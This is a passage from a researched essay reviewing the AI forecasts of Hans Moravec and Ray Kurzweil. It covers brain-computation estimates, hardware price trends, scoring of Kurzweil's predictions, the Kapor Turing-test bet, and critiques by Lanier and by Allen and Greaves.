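Moravec did not know whether the retina was typical of the brain. It has to be thin and transparent, and vision matters so much for survival that evolution may have packed the retina unusually densely with computation, which would make his brain figure too high. Or evolution may have found better designs for the rest of the brain, which does not have to be transparent, and his figure would be too low. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), he called the scaling "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

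The choice of method affects the date. Going from 10¹² to 10¹⁴ takes between six and seven doublings. That is about seven years at one doubling a year, the pace Moravec saw in the late 1990s, and about fourteen years at the pace Epoch AI later measured for the GPUs that machine learning researchers use.

Moravec offered two checks on the larger figure. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS at chess, a thirtieth of his brain estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, but nobody had measured that efficiency. If the brain estimate had been 10¹³, the efficiency would have had to be about a third, and at 10¹⁶ about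 one part in three thousand. A reader could find any of these plausible, so the comparison with Deep Blue hardly tests the estimate.

The other check used memory. Computers had long come with roughly one megabyte for each MIPS. Moravec assigned one byte to each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses and got 100 million megabytes, which at that ratio matches 100 million MIPS. The byte per synapse was a guess, though Sandberg thought experience with modelling supported it.

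Moravec's estimate of the speed a computer would need also assumes that somebody has written or trained very good software. Divided among 100 billion neurons, his figure comes to 1,000 instructions a second for each, which he admitted was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He was assuming efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, as his vision programs did for the retina.

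Later work has not changed Moravec's estimate much. Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts for the foundation Open Philanthropy, thought that ten times Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ would more likely than not be enough.

### How the dates moved

Moravec revised his forecast several times. The table combines his original texts with his 2004 recollections, which are the only evidence here for the late 1970s.

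| Written | Operations per second | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 essay | about 10¹² | $1 million | 1986 |
| Late 1970s, as recalled in 2004 | about 10¹² | Supercomputer class, funded like the weapons laboratories | about 20 years on |
| *Mind Children*, 1988 | 10¹³ | $10 million supercomputer | before 2010 |
| *Mind Children*, 1988 | 10¹³ | $1,000 personal computer | by 2030 |
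| Journal paper, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 home computer | 2020s, "before 2030" |
| Replies to commentators, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | Ordinary research workstation | about 2017 to 2020 |

Moravec's 2004 account gives the small machine in *Mind Children* a price of $10,000 and a date of "about 2020 or 2030". The book itself gives $1,000 and 2030, in a sentence that the AI researcher Paul Christiano quoted in a later online debate. The book's figures are the correct ones, and Moravec probably misremembered the price.

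Between 1988 and 1998 Moravec raised his estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain tenfold, yet the date he gave for a cheap machine with that power stayed about the same. A tenfold increase requires more than three extra doublings, but he had also redrawn his price curve, and the faster growth made up the difference. His chart of 150 computers showed the power that $1,000 bought doubling every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s. He wrote that the trend showed no sign of slowing, and that there was even some suggestion that doubling times would shrink further.

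Moravec estimated that a personal computer ran at about 100 MIPS in 1997 and that matching the human brain would take 100 million MIPS, which is about twenty doublings. Computers would reach that level in 2017 if their speed doubled every year, in 2027 if it doubled every 18 months, and in 2037 if it doubled every two years. His forecast of the 2020s therefore implied a doubling time between one year and 18 months, which allowed for some slowing from the rapid growth of the 1990s.

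### Hardware dates and AI dates

Sources disagree about what the 1988 dates refer to. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on the dangers of AI, argued against all forecasts of this type in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). The essay is an imaginary conversation in which a character named Moravec says that *Mind Children* projects strong AI for "2010 or thereabouts". The character reasons that supercomputers will by then match the brain's 10¹³ operations a second, so strong AI should arrive.

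In the comments Christiano called this uncharitable and most likely a misreading. The sentence he quoted says that, if the rate of improvement continued, the two machines in the table would have the power "required for a humanlike computer" at the two dates. Christiano took the book to mean that AI would transform the world some time between 2010 and 2030, with wide error bars. Gwern Branwen, discussing the 1998 paper, made the narrower point that Moravec predicted when hardware would be cheap without committing to how long researchers would need to make use of it. Yudkowsky replied that ten more years had passed by 1998, and that Moravec might have updated a forecast that was starting to look bad.

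Another participant, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, quoted a comment claiming that Moravec predicted intelligent machines themselves for 2028 on page 68, headed "Human equivalence in 40 years". Kokotajlo skimmed the book and found that Moravec was forecasting a personal computer with human-equivalent computing power in forty years. The closest he found to a date for machine ability was on page 70, where Moravec describes a robot working beside people "in half a century", or roughly 2038. Its reasoning would be far better than a person's, and its perception and movement about as good.

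The book does not contain the forecast that Yudkowsky's character makes. Its heading links human equivalence to cheap computers because Moravec expected AI researchers to work on ordinary machines, not supercomputers. The publisher also promised, in its description of the book, that machines would reach human equivalence within forty years.

Moravec also gave dates for machine intelligence itself, so the defence that he dated only hardware goes too far. He introduced his 2004 list of hardware dates as a history of when he expected "human level robotic intelligence" to arrive. In 1998 he told the commentators that he was happy to spend his time "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020". He also described a model in which a thousand researchers each have a 100-MIPS workstation whose power doubles every year. They succeed in year 20, when each workstation reaches 100 million MIPS, with no delay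 for software. If he fired all but ten and gave each of those ten a supercomputer costing $10 million a year, the hardware would be ready in year 14, though he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then.

His 1998 paper was more cautious than that model. It compared human abilities to a landscape that computers slowly flood, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He wrote that at the present rate the water would cover the peaks "within another half century", or by about 2048. That year, Moravec thus expected the cheap hardware before 2030, AI around 2020, and full human ability within fifty years. In summary, he dated hardware carefully and expected AI to arrive with it or within two decades of it.

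### When the hardware arrived

*Mind Children* predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10¹³ operations a second by 2010. Virginia Tech's Macintosh cluster passed that speed in 2004 for well under $10 million. A footnote in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* says Moravec "just about nailed" the date and gives the actual year as 2008, but the Virginia Tech cluster shows that 2008 is too late.

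The personal computer that *Mind Children* predicted for 2030 also came early, if a GPU counts. In 2020, the V100 provided 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar, or 10¹³ FLOP/s per $1,000.

AI chips reached Moravec's later target, 10¹⁴ operations a second for $1,000, in the mid-2020s. Epoch AI measures chips in bit-operations, which are operations multiplied by the number of bits in each number handled. At the end of 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 1.4×10¹² bit-operations a second. Dividing by 16, for the 16-bit numbers common in machine learning, gives about 9×10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar, or 9×10¹³ for $1,000, up from 3.5×10¹³ at the start of 2023. Prices have roughly doubled since 1998, so Moravec's $1,000 was worth about $2,000 in 2025 money. Adjusted for inflation, chips reached his target around the end of 2024.

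These are data-centre chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so nobody could buy $1,000 worth. But consumer hardware reached the forecast level at almost the same time. In January 2025 Nvidia began selling the GeForce RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card rated at about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 32-bit numbers, at a list price of $1,999, though shops often charged more. On this measure, Moravec's forecast from 27 years earlier was right.

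The forecast looks worse in MIPS, the unit Moravec used. He took his MIPS figures from benchmark programs that exercise memory and decision-making as well as arithmetic. For GPUs, Our World in Data plots the theoretical peak, which a program reaches only if it keeps thousands of arithmetic units supplied with data. The general-purpose processor in a $1,000 computer of the mid-2020s still reaches only about a hundredth of 100 million MIPS.

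The GPU is the fairer comparison for Moravec's purpose, because detecting edges across an image is the kind of repetitive parallel work it does best. Moravec had not expected such chips to matter for long, but their advantage over ordinary processors grew. In 1998 Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, pointed out that the paper assumed a general-purpose machine, and that specialised circuits might deliver the power sooner. Moravec agreed that graphics hardware was a strong example, but added that "even there the advantage may be fleeting", since ordinary processors were already taking over the work of modems.

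The move from general-purpose processors to parallel ones may also explain why Moravec's date held up. The yearly doubling he saw in the late 1990s did not last, but twenty doublings between 1997 and 2025 average one every 1.4 years, faster than the two-year pace Epoch AI found for GPUs in its earlier analysis. The one-time gain from the move to parallel processors presumably accounts for the difference.

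The forecast clearly fails on memory. Moravec's paper specified 100 million megabytes as well as 100 million MIPS, and faster chips meet only the second requirement. The RTX 5090 has 32,000 megabytes, about three thousand times too few, and fast memory on the scale he specified would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

### From lizards to people

Moravec expected robots to approach human ability by way of animal abilities. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, ranked the best computer-controlled robots with the simpler invertebrates and thought that a thousandfold gain in computing over the next decade would make reptile-like machines possible. By 1998 he had moved the lizard to 2010. *Rise of the Robots*, another of his articles, also gave 2010 for person-sized robots of that kind. His fullest version, from 2000, had four generations:

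- Lizard, 5,000 MIPS, perhaps by 2010. The robot can carry out almost any simple chore that someone has programmed, but it cannot adapt.
- Mouse, 100,000 MIPS. It learns on the job, because built-in signals reward it for working fast and punish it for breaking things.
- Monkey, 5 million MIPS. It rehearses actions in a simulation of objects and people, and can learn a skill by imitation.
- Human, 100 million MIPS. It generalises and reasons abstractly, by joining reasoning programs to the monkey's simulator.

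Moravec argued that this path needed "no great theories or insights", because evolution had followed it in small steps, each useful in itself. Robots would likewise develop in stages, from factory vehicles and vacuum cleaners to machines with arms, with sales funding each improvement. He supported the analogy by arguing that the memory of large computers had grown about as much each decade as the largest nervous systems had every hundred million years, though he conceded that his matching of bits to neurons was arbitrary. The comparison shows that computer memory was growing quickly, but not that computers would acquire abilities in the same order as animals.

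His laboratory's record gave the plan some support. In 1980 a robot called the Stanford Cart took five hours to cover 30 metres, and mapped a few dozen points from about twenty sets of camera images. Twenty years later Moravec's program extracted about 100,000 measurements from a similar number of images, on a computer a thousand times as fast. But part of the improvement came from software. In 1992 his group found methods that cut the computation needed for three-dimensional mapping a hundredfold, a gain that would otherwise have required almost seven doublings of hardware speed.

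The lizard is the only animal in Moravec's scheme with a clear date, 2010, and the plan failed there. Ordinary desktop processors passed the required 5,000 MIPS well before then, but no robot that could do almost any simple chore went on sale that year. Moravec was right that a vacuum cleaner would be the first mass-market home robot, though the popular models of the 2000s mostly bumped their way around a room, without the maps he had described.

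Moravec expected robots to gain abstract reasoning last, when a reasoning program was added to a machine that already understood the physical world. Language models instead learned to answer questions, write programs and work through mathematical arguments by training on text, with no body and no earlier lizard or mouse stage. His landscape of human abilities, in which higher ground is harder for machines to reach, fits this outcome better than his animal stages do. It put theorem proving in the foothills and hand-eye coordination on the peaks, and machines did become good at theorem proving long before hand-eye coordination. But it also put social interaction on the peaks, and machines learned to converse much earlier than he expected.

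One part of the route Moravec predicted matched what happened. In his 1998 paper he wrote that computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as those in the robots, would process large sets of training examples, and that the makers would then copy the results into every robot sold. Developers of language models work in a similar way, although customers mostly use the finished program in a data centre rather than on their own machines.

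Moravec misjudged who would pay for those big computers. In 1998 a commentator, David Villa, asked why someone shouldn't spend $20 million on a supercomputer for AI. Moravec answered that the true cost would be at least hundreds of millions, and that too few people saw a need for it or believed it would pay off. He expected commercial robots to attract larger sums later. Larger sums did come, but mostly for software that runs in data centres. Epoch AI estimates that buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last three months of 2025.

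## Kurzweil's exponential curves and the 2029 date

Ray Kurzweil extrapolated the same kind of price curve as Moravec, but he claimed to know why the curve existed and expected it to get steeper. He was an inventor whose companies had built reading machines for blind people, music synthesisers and speech recognition software. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and again in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test, a version of Turing's imitation game, by 2029.

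### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), published between the two books, treated technology as a continuation of biological evolution. Engineers use each generation of tools to build the next, for example by designing new chips on computers that contain the previous ones. Kurzweil concluded that measures such as speed per dollar grow exponentially. As computing gets cheaper and more useful, people also spend more on improving it, and he thought this made the growth rate itself rise.

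Kurzweil's evidence was a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, showing how many instructions per second $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation. The chart covered five technologies: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. On a logarithmic scale, steady exponential growth makes a straight line, but his points curved upwards. Speed per dollar took three years to double in the period from 1910 to 1950 and two years from then until 1966. By 2001 it was doubling annually.

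Kurzweil accepted that progress in any single technology follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then flat as it nears a physical limit. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when the parts of a transistor would be a few atoms wide. But in his account, a new technology had taken over each time an old one neared its limit, which had already happened four times. He thought three-dimensional circuits would come next, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes.

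Some critics compared the trend to rabbits in a new habitat, which multiply until the food runs out. Kurzweil replied that technical progress feeds on the growing stock of earlier inventions and on the variety of problems people want to solve, and that neither would run short in this century. Even if he was right, the next technology may not be ready when the current one stalls. Four successful transitions between technologies are encouraging evidence, but they don't establish a law. The philosopher John Searle, who reviewed the 1999 book for The New York Review of Books, pointed out that the law was Kurzweil's own invention.

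Kurzweil backed the argument with a small mathematical model, which he refined in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. Let V be the computing speed that a fixed sum buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that speed is proportional to knowledge, and that people gain knowledge at a rate proportional to the speed of their computers:

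V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

Together these give W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), ordinary exponential growth with a constant doubling time. He then added N, the amount people spend on computing, which also grows exponentially, as N = c₃e^(c₄t). If knowledge grows in proportion to N times V, the solution is

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) e^(c₄t)]

In Kurzweil's model, the exponent itself grows exponentially, so the doubling time of computing power keeps shrinking. This result follows from the model's assumptions, but they are generous. In the model, doubling computing power always doubles the rate at which new knowledge is produced, while real engineers may find each improvement harder than the last.

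To get dates, Kurzweil fitted a curve of this type to his data. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, then

S = 10^[6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00]

The formula gives about 2.5 billion for 2000 and about 10¹⁶ for 2023. The implied doubling time falls from four years in 1900 to fourteen months in 2000 and eleven months in 2023.

Kurzweil's later figures do not support his claim that growth speeds up. *The Singularity is Nearer*, his 2024 sequel, reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005, after inflation. His formula implies a gain of about 220,000 times over the same period, roughly twenty times the reported figure. The reported gain equals between thirteen and fourteen doublings, or one every sixteen months. That is fast, but slower than the yearly doubling he reported in 2001, which his theory required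 to become faster still.

Kurzweil's more modest claim, that the trend would continue beyond any one way of building computers, has held up better. Ordinary processors stopped gaining much speed from faster clocks in the mid-2000s, and GPUs kept the price of arithmetic falling. But GPUs were still fairly conventional silicon chips, and nanotubes played no part.

### How much computing, and by when

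Moravec had started from the retina. Kurzweil at first counted connections between neurons, as Sandberg did in his reply to Moravec:

10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections each × 200 calculations per second = 2×10¹⁶ calculations per second.

Kurzweil's estimate, which he considered deliberately high, is 200 times Moravec's 1998 figure. He argued that even a large error in it would move the date by only a few years.

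In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil switched to Moravec's level of detail, which reproduces what each brain region does without copying its individual cells. He estimated the computing power needed for the whole brain by scaling up from simulations of parts of it. A simulation of the regions that process sound implied about 10¹⁴ calculations a second, and one of the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, implied 10¹⁵. He adopted 10¹⁶ to be safe.

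Copying a particular person's brain, including the behaviour of every neuron and connection, would take more computing power. Kurzweil assumed 100 signals a second through each of the 10¹⁴ connections and a thousand calculations for each signal, which comes to 10¹⁹ calculations a second. By his formula, $1,000 would buy that much in about 2031, eight years after it would buy 10¹⁶. At the doubling time of 1.7 years that Epoch AI measured for recent AI chips, that thousandfold gain would take seventeen years. So he could tolerate large errors in his brain estimate because he expected faster growth than has occurred.

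Kurzweil's date for when $1,000 would buy a brain's worth of computing varies slightly across his writings. In 1999 he gave 2019. His 2001 essay gives "around 2020" in the text but 2023 in the calculation. His 2005 book gives the same two dates, although by then he had halved his estimate of the brain's computing power. He also forecast that supercomputers would reach 2×10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2010, but they reached that speed in 2012.

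His forecasts for cheap machines were much less accurate. In 2020 the V100 delivered less than a thousandth of the speed per dollar that he had predicted for 2019. In 2023, $1,000 of AI chips fell short of 10¹⁶ by a factor of about 200, even after adjusting for inflation. If prices keep falling at the recent rate, chips will reach that level in the mid-2030s. Kurzweil had assumed that chips designed for neural network arithmetic would be at least a hundred times cheaper to use than ordinary processors, a saving equal to about six years of progress on his curve. GPUs gave roughly that advantage, but prices still missed his target.

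In *The Singularity Is Nearer* Kurzweil lowered his estimate of the brain's computing to 10¹⁴, the figure Moravec had published in 1998. By that standard the hardware arrived around 2024, as it did for Moravec, and Kurzweil could say the world was on schedule. The lower figure is defensible and lies well inside Carlsmith's range. But hardware was far behind the curve in his price forecast, and reducing the requirement a hundredfold offset most of that error. He kept the 2029 date throughout. If the date had depended on the amount of computing a brain does, the reduction should have brought it forward by about six years on his own curve.

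Kurzweil separately forecasts that 2045 will bring what he calls the Singularity, a period of change so fast that people without technological enhancement could not follow it. The research group AI Impacts reconstructed the argument in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ calculations a second in the early 2030s, and annual spending on computing to reach a trillion dollars. The machines bought in a year would then perform 10²⁶ calculations a second, equal to ten billion human brains at 10¹⁶ each. By the mid-2040s he expected $1,000 to buy that much, so that a year's purchases would have a billion times the computing power of all living people. The formula in his appendix reaches 10²⁶ per $1,000 only in 2049, and the calculation covers only the amount of computing, not what the machines would do.

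### Scanning the brain for its software

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil called fast hardware necessary but not sufficient for machine intelligence, and in Edge's *The Singularity* he said the controversial question was whether the software would exist. Critics sometimes wrongly say he thought hardware alone was enough. To put a date on machine intelligence, he also needed to predict when the software would arrive.

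Kurzweil thought engineers could build an intelligent machine by scanning the brain and copying the design that nature had already produced. They might slice a frozen brain into very thin layers and record every neuron and connection. They might also scan living brains from outside and, by about 2030, from within, using robots the size of blood cells sent through the capillaries. In *Singularity is Near Epilogue* (2005), he described running the brain's algorithms on far more powerful hardware.

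This route gave Kurzweil another exponential trend to extrapolate. According to AI Impacts' summary of the book, he held that the resolution of scanning tools doubled every year, that databases of brain data doubled about as fast, and that working models would soon follow the data. He therefore expected scanning to be good enough in the 2020s. A timeline of his forecasts in Computerwoche, a German computing magazine, lists computers simulating an entire human brain in 2025 and machines matching human intelligence in 2030. The step from data to working models is the weakest in the argument, and Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, later focused his criticism on it.

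The scans did not arrive on that schedule, and no one simulated a human brain in 2025. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion. In 2025 another project, MICrONS, mapped one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, and a human brain has more than a million times that volume. Scanners that work on living people still can't see individual synapses.

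Engineers built the programs that learned to converse by training large neural networks on text. They chose designs because they worked, and did not derive them from brain scans. Neural networks do draw on neuroscience in a general way, but on discoveries made long before the scans that Kurzweil was counting on. In the introduction to *The Singularity is Nearer*, he credited the advances in AI to new algorithms and the emergence of large bodies of data, and did not mention scanning as a cause.

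In 2001, Kurzweil described something much like the route that later succeeded. He wrote that people could train massively parallel neural networks to understand language, that computers would be able to read and model what they read by the 2010s, and that they could then read all the world's literature. He added that only one system needs to learn a skill, because others can copy the result. He cited his own speech recogniser, which his team had trained on thousands of hours of recordings and which customers could then download in seconds. GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on millions of web pages, appeared in 2019. His forecast about language was one of his better predictions, though he called brain scanning the "most compelling scenario" and based much of his case for 2029 on it.

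### Scoring the predictions

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains long lists of predictions for 2009, 2019 and 2029, so other people can check Kurzweil's record in more detail than that of most futurists. He checked it himself first, in a 2010 review called *How My Predictions Are Faring*, which covered 147 predictions for 2009. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct" because they came true within a year or two, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The entirely and essentially correct predictions together make up 86 per cent. RIA Novosti (2026), the Russian news agency, gave 86 per cent as the accuracy he claims for his forecasts in general, but the figure is his own assessment of one book's predictions for one year.

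Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, asked outside volunteers to judge the predictions for 2009. He reported in *Assessing Kurzweil* that they found about as many right as wrong, which he considered a good result for forecasts made ten years ahead. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) used the book as one of five case studies in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* and concluded that experts who predict the course of AI are generally overconfident.

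Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019, splitting the predictions into 105 separate statements. For *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, each volunteer received the statements in random order and marked them on a five-point scale from true to false. Of 46 people who signed up, 34 returned marks, and 24 of them judged all 105 statements. They made 3,078 judgements in total, which Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reported as follows:

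- true, 12 per cent
- weakly true, 12 per cent
- cannot decide, 10 per cent
- weakly false, 15 per cent
- false, 52 per cent

Outsiders gave Kurzweil about half marks for his ten-year predictions and about a quarter for his twenty-year ones. Many of the failures came from his assumption that virtual reality would become convincing, with telephone calls that made the other person seem to be in the room and full-body devices that reproduced touch. He based many separate predictions on that assumption. One person who marked both sets thought that he had overestimated changes in devices and biology, and had done much better on software.

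The gap between Kurzweil's 86 per cent and the volunteers' rating of roughly half for the same year has several causes. Kurzweil knew what he had meant, while the volunteers had only his words. A commentator on Armstrong's first assessment noted that misreadings tend to hurt a forecaster, because most random predictions are false. The same commentator thought that only sympathetic readers give vague predictions the benefit of the doubt, and forecasters are the most sympathetic readers of their own predictions. Kurzweil also counted predictions that came true late as correct.

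Kurzweil's compound predictions were also hard to grade. He predicted that massively parallel neural networks and genetic algorithms would be in wide use in 2019. Neural networks were, but genetic algorithms, which evolve programs by mutation and selection, remained a niche method. A generous grader would call the prediction mostly right because the important half came true, while a strict one would call it false.

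None of these scores accounts for how difficult the predictions were. A forecaster can score well by predicting that computers will get smaller, and poorly by making a few insightful predictions among many wrong details. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* criticizes Kurzweil for choosing convenient trends and telling too detailed a story. Adding details makes a story less likely to be true as a whole, even when readers find it more convincing. Kurzweil's record is at least a reason to discount his stated confidence about machine intelligence, but it provides little evidence about his most important date, 2029.

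### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. It was the first wager that the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, agreed to administer. *Bet 1* (2002) sets the stake at $20,000. The money will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

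Kapor argued that people have bodies, emotions and a lifetime of experience, and that a skilled judge could draw on all of these in conversation. He thought Kurzweil had to explain how a machine would acquire such knowledge. He believed scanned books would not be enough, because people learn mainly from experience and supplement it with books. Kurzweil replied, in essence, that engineers would copy the brain's methods and that machines could have virtual bodies if they needed them.

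Programs trained on text have since done far better than Kapor's argument would suggest, because people write a great deal about bodies and feelings. But Kapor was right that the important question was where a machine's knowledge would come from. The answer was closer to scanning books, which he dismissed, than to the brain scanning Kurzweil preferred.

The rules of the bet, which Kurzweil (2002) published in *A wager on the Turing test*, are much stricter than most people's idea of the test. Three judges each interview four candidates, the computer and three people, by text message. Each interview lasts two hours, according to the rules quoted in the prediction market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, which makes 24 hours in all, six of them with the computer. To win, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges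 also rank the candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

Weaker tests have produced false alarms. In 2014 the organisers of an event in London announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed, after it persuaded a third of the judges in five-minute chats that it was a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. As the Long Now Foundation recounted in *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil refused to claim victory and published a transcript to show how poor the program was. He predicted a long run of dubious claims before a real success. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest for chatbots, had also never awarded its grand prize when it closed in 2020, according to Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*

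Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, then produced much better evidence in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). They recruited students and paid online participants as interrogators. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes and had to choose the human, so a machine as convincing as the person would be chosen half the time. Interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the person 73 per cent of the time and Meta's Llama 3.1 56 per cent of the time. They chose ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that matches patterns in what the user types, 23 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4o 21 per cent of the time.

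The two best results depended on a prompt that told the model to play a shy young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. Without that prompt, GPT-4.5's win rate was only 36 per cent. The results are still valid because the test measures imitation, but a writer supplied the character the model played.

Turing had forecast that interrogators would make the correct identification no more than 70 per cent of the time. In the study, they were right 27 per cent of the time against GPT-4.5, so machines met his threshold, about 25 years after the date he gave.

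But it does not settle the bet. Each judge in the bet has 24 times as long with the computer and can return to earlier answers, look for contradictions or invent unusual puzzles. A character that is convincing for eight messages may not be convincing for two hours. The computer must also hide abilities that no person has, such as knowing every subject and writing instantly. AI companies usually train their products to admit that they are machines, so somebody would have to build a contestant specially, and $20,000 for charity is a small incentive to do so.

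Kurzweil's bet with Kapor remains open. In September 2025, the 524 people who had answered the question *Will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?* (2020) on the forecasting site Metaculus gave Kurzweil an 85 per cent chance of winning before 2030. Many experts once dismissed his prediction. Kurzweil recalls that a Stanford conference on it drew about a thousand people, who mostly agreed that it would happen, but in a hundred years instead of thirty. He may have exaggerated the figures over time.

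Kurzweil has kept the date but increasingly attaches it to something else. At the HumanX conference in San Francisco on 7 April 2026, he said that AGI would certainly arrive by 2029 at the latest, while conceding that its definition can be vague, as Lee Bo-hee (2026) reported in the South Korean newspaper *Seoul Shinmun*. In 2005 he had used the Turing test as his sign of human-level intelligence. He now describes AGI as a computer that can do any job or task a person can do, and do it better and faster. A program could win the bet by text message and be unable to rewire a house, so he may win his money in 2029 and still be wrong about AGI. He plans to publish his next book that year, under the title *AGI Is Here!*

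## The objection that software, not hardware, is the bottleneck

Most of Kurzweil's critics accepted that computers would keep getting cheaper but doubted that anyone would know what to run on them, a doubt McCarthy had raised in his comments to Moravec in 1976. Some thought that software barely improves. Others thought it could improve only as fast as scientists came to understand the mind, or that the right algorithms would turn up at a date nobody could predict by extrapolation.

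### Software that gets slower

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, attacked the forecasts of Kurzweil and Moravec in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000). He accepted the hardware trend and estimated that a computer a million times faster than his own might be a cheap consumer product in about thirty years. But he argued that programmers did not write much better software as their machines improved, which he called the "Great Shame" of computer science. He even saw a reverse Moore's law, in which programs become slower and more bloated until they use up the new hardware's added capacity.

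His example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop so that he could search them. Around 1990 it took about an hour. Ten years later he had a far faster laptop with far more storage, and the indexing ran overnight. Lanier gave several reasons:

- Many jobs grow faster than their size. If the time needed rises with the square of the number of files, for instance, a computer four times as fast can handle only twice as many files in the same time.
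- Parts of a computer improve at different rates. Disks had grown faster than the connections that carry data to and from them.
- Large programs accumulate old code, and programmers spend more and more effort making the pieces work together.

He traced much of the trouble to what he called brittleness. "Software breaks before it bends", he wrote, so one small error can stop a whole program.

The laptop comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the newer laptop had many more files to index. Lanier conceded that he was not being entirely fair, since speech recognition and translation had improved. Kurzweil took up speech recognition in his reply, *One Half an Argument*, published by Edge. He wrote that in 1985 $5,000 bought a program that knew 1,000 words, needed three hours of training and could not follow continuous speech, while a far better one now cost $50. This answers the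 claim that software does not improve, but it does little to explain why the software improved, because the cheaper program also ran on a much faster computer.

Ten years later Kurzweil had a better example, from a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The mathematician Martin Grötschel had studied a standard production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988. By 2003 it took about a minute, roughly 43 million times faster. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms about 43,000. This progress did not require an understanding of intelligence, since production planning, unlike common sense, has an exact mathematical statement. But Grötschel's result makes it hard to argue that software in general does not improve.

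Lanier also considered whether a computer could overcome its programmers' limits by learning. He imagined a neural network on an ordinary operating system that grew, thanks to Moore's law, until it had a moment of insight and rewrote the operating system. He doubted this because, in every example he knew, the layers of a system that change fast cannot change very much. Germs, for example, adapt quickly to a new drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls.

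Neural networks have since become a counterexample. Training changes their parameters quickly and extensively, so the same program can translate, write code or label photographs, depending on the data it was trained on. The code that runs these networks is still as brittle as Lanier said, and a language model stops working when its server crashes.

### Whether scientists must understand the mind first

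Paul Allen and Mark Greaves, a computer scientist who worked with him, raised a different objection in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, which *MIT Technology Review* published in October 2011. They did not deny that software improves, but they argued that running today's programs faster would not produce a mind, and that writing the right programs would require a scientific understanding of human cognition, which had hardly begun.

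AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lists three routes to the software in Allen and Greaves' argument: understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves expected all three to be slow, mainly because of what they called the "complexity brake". As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to go further, so understanding does not speed up as computing does. To meet Kurzweil's 2045 date, neuroscience would have to accelerate enormously.

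They also argued that scanning the brain would not be enough, as Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* recounted at the time. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not let us simulate a bird in flight, because we would also need to know how the parts work together. A full wiring diagram of a brain would likewise leave out what the neurons do. This is a strong objection to Kurzweil's favourite route. The record since 2011 supports it, since no general-purpose AI system has come out of the fly and mouse brain maps.

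Kurzweil answered within a week in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that Allen appeared not to have read the book whose title he had borrowed, since Allen cited only the 2001 essay. Kurzweil's main argument against the complexity brake was that the brain's design contains relatively little information. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, which compress to about 50 million because so much of it repeats. He attributed half of that, 25 million bytes or roughly a million lines of code, to the brain. He argued that the brain looks far more complicated than this because it repeats the same patterns billions of times and fills in the detail by learning.

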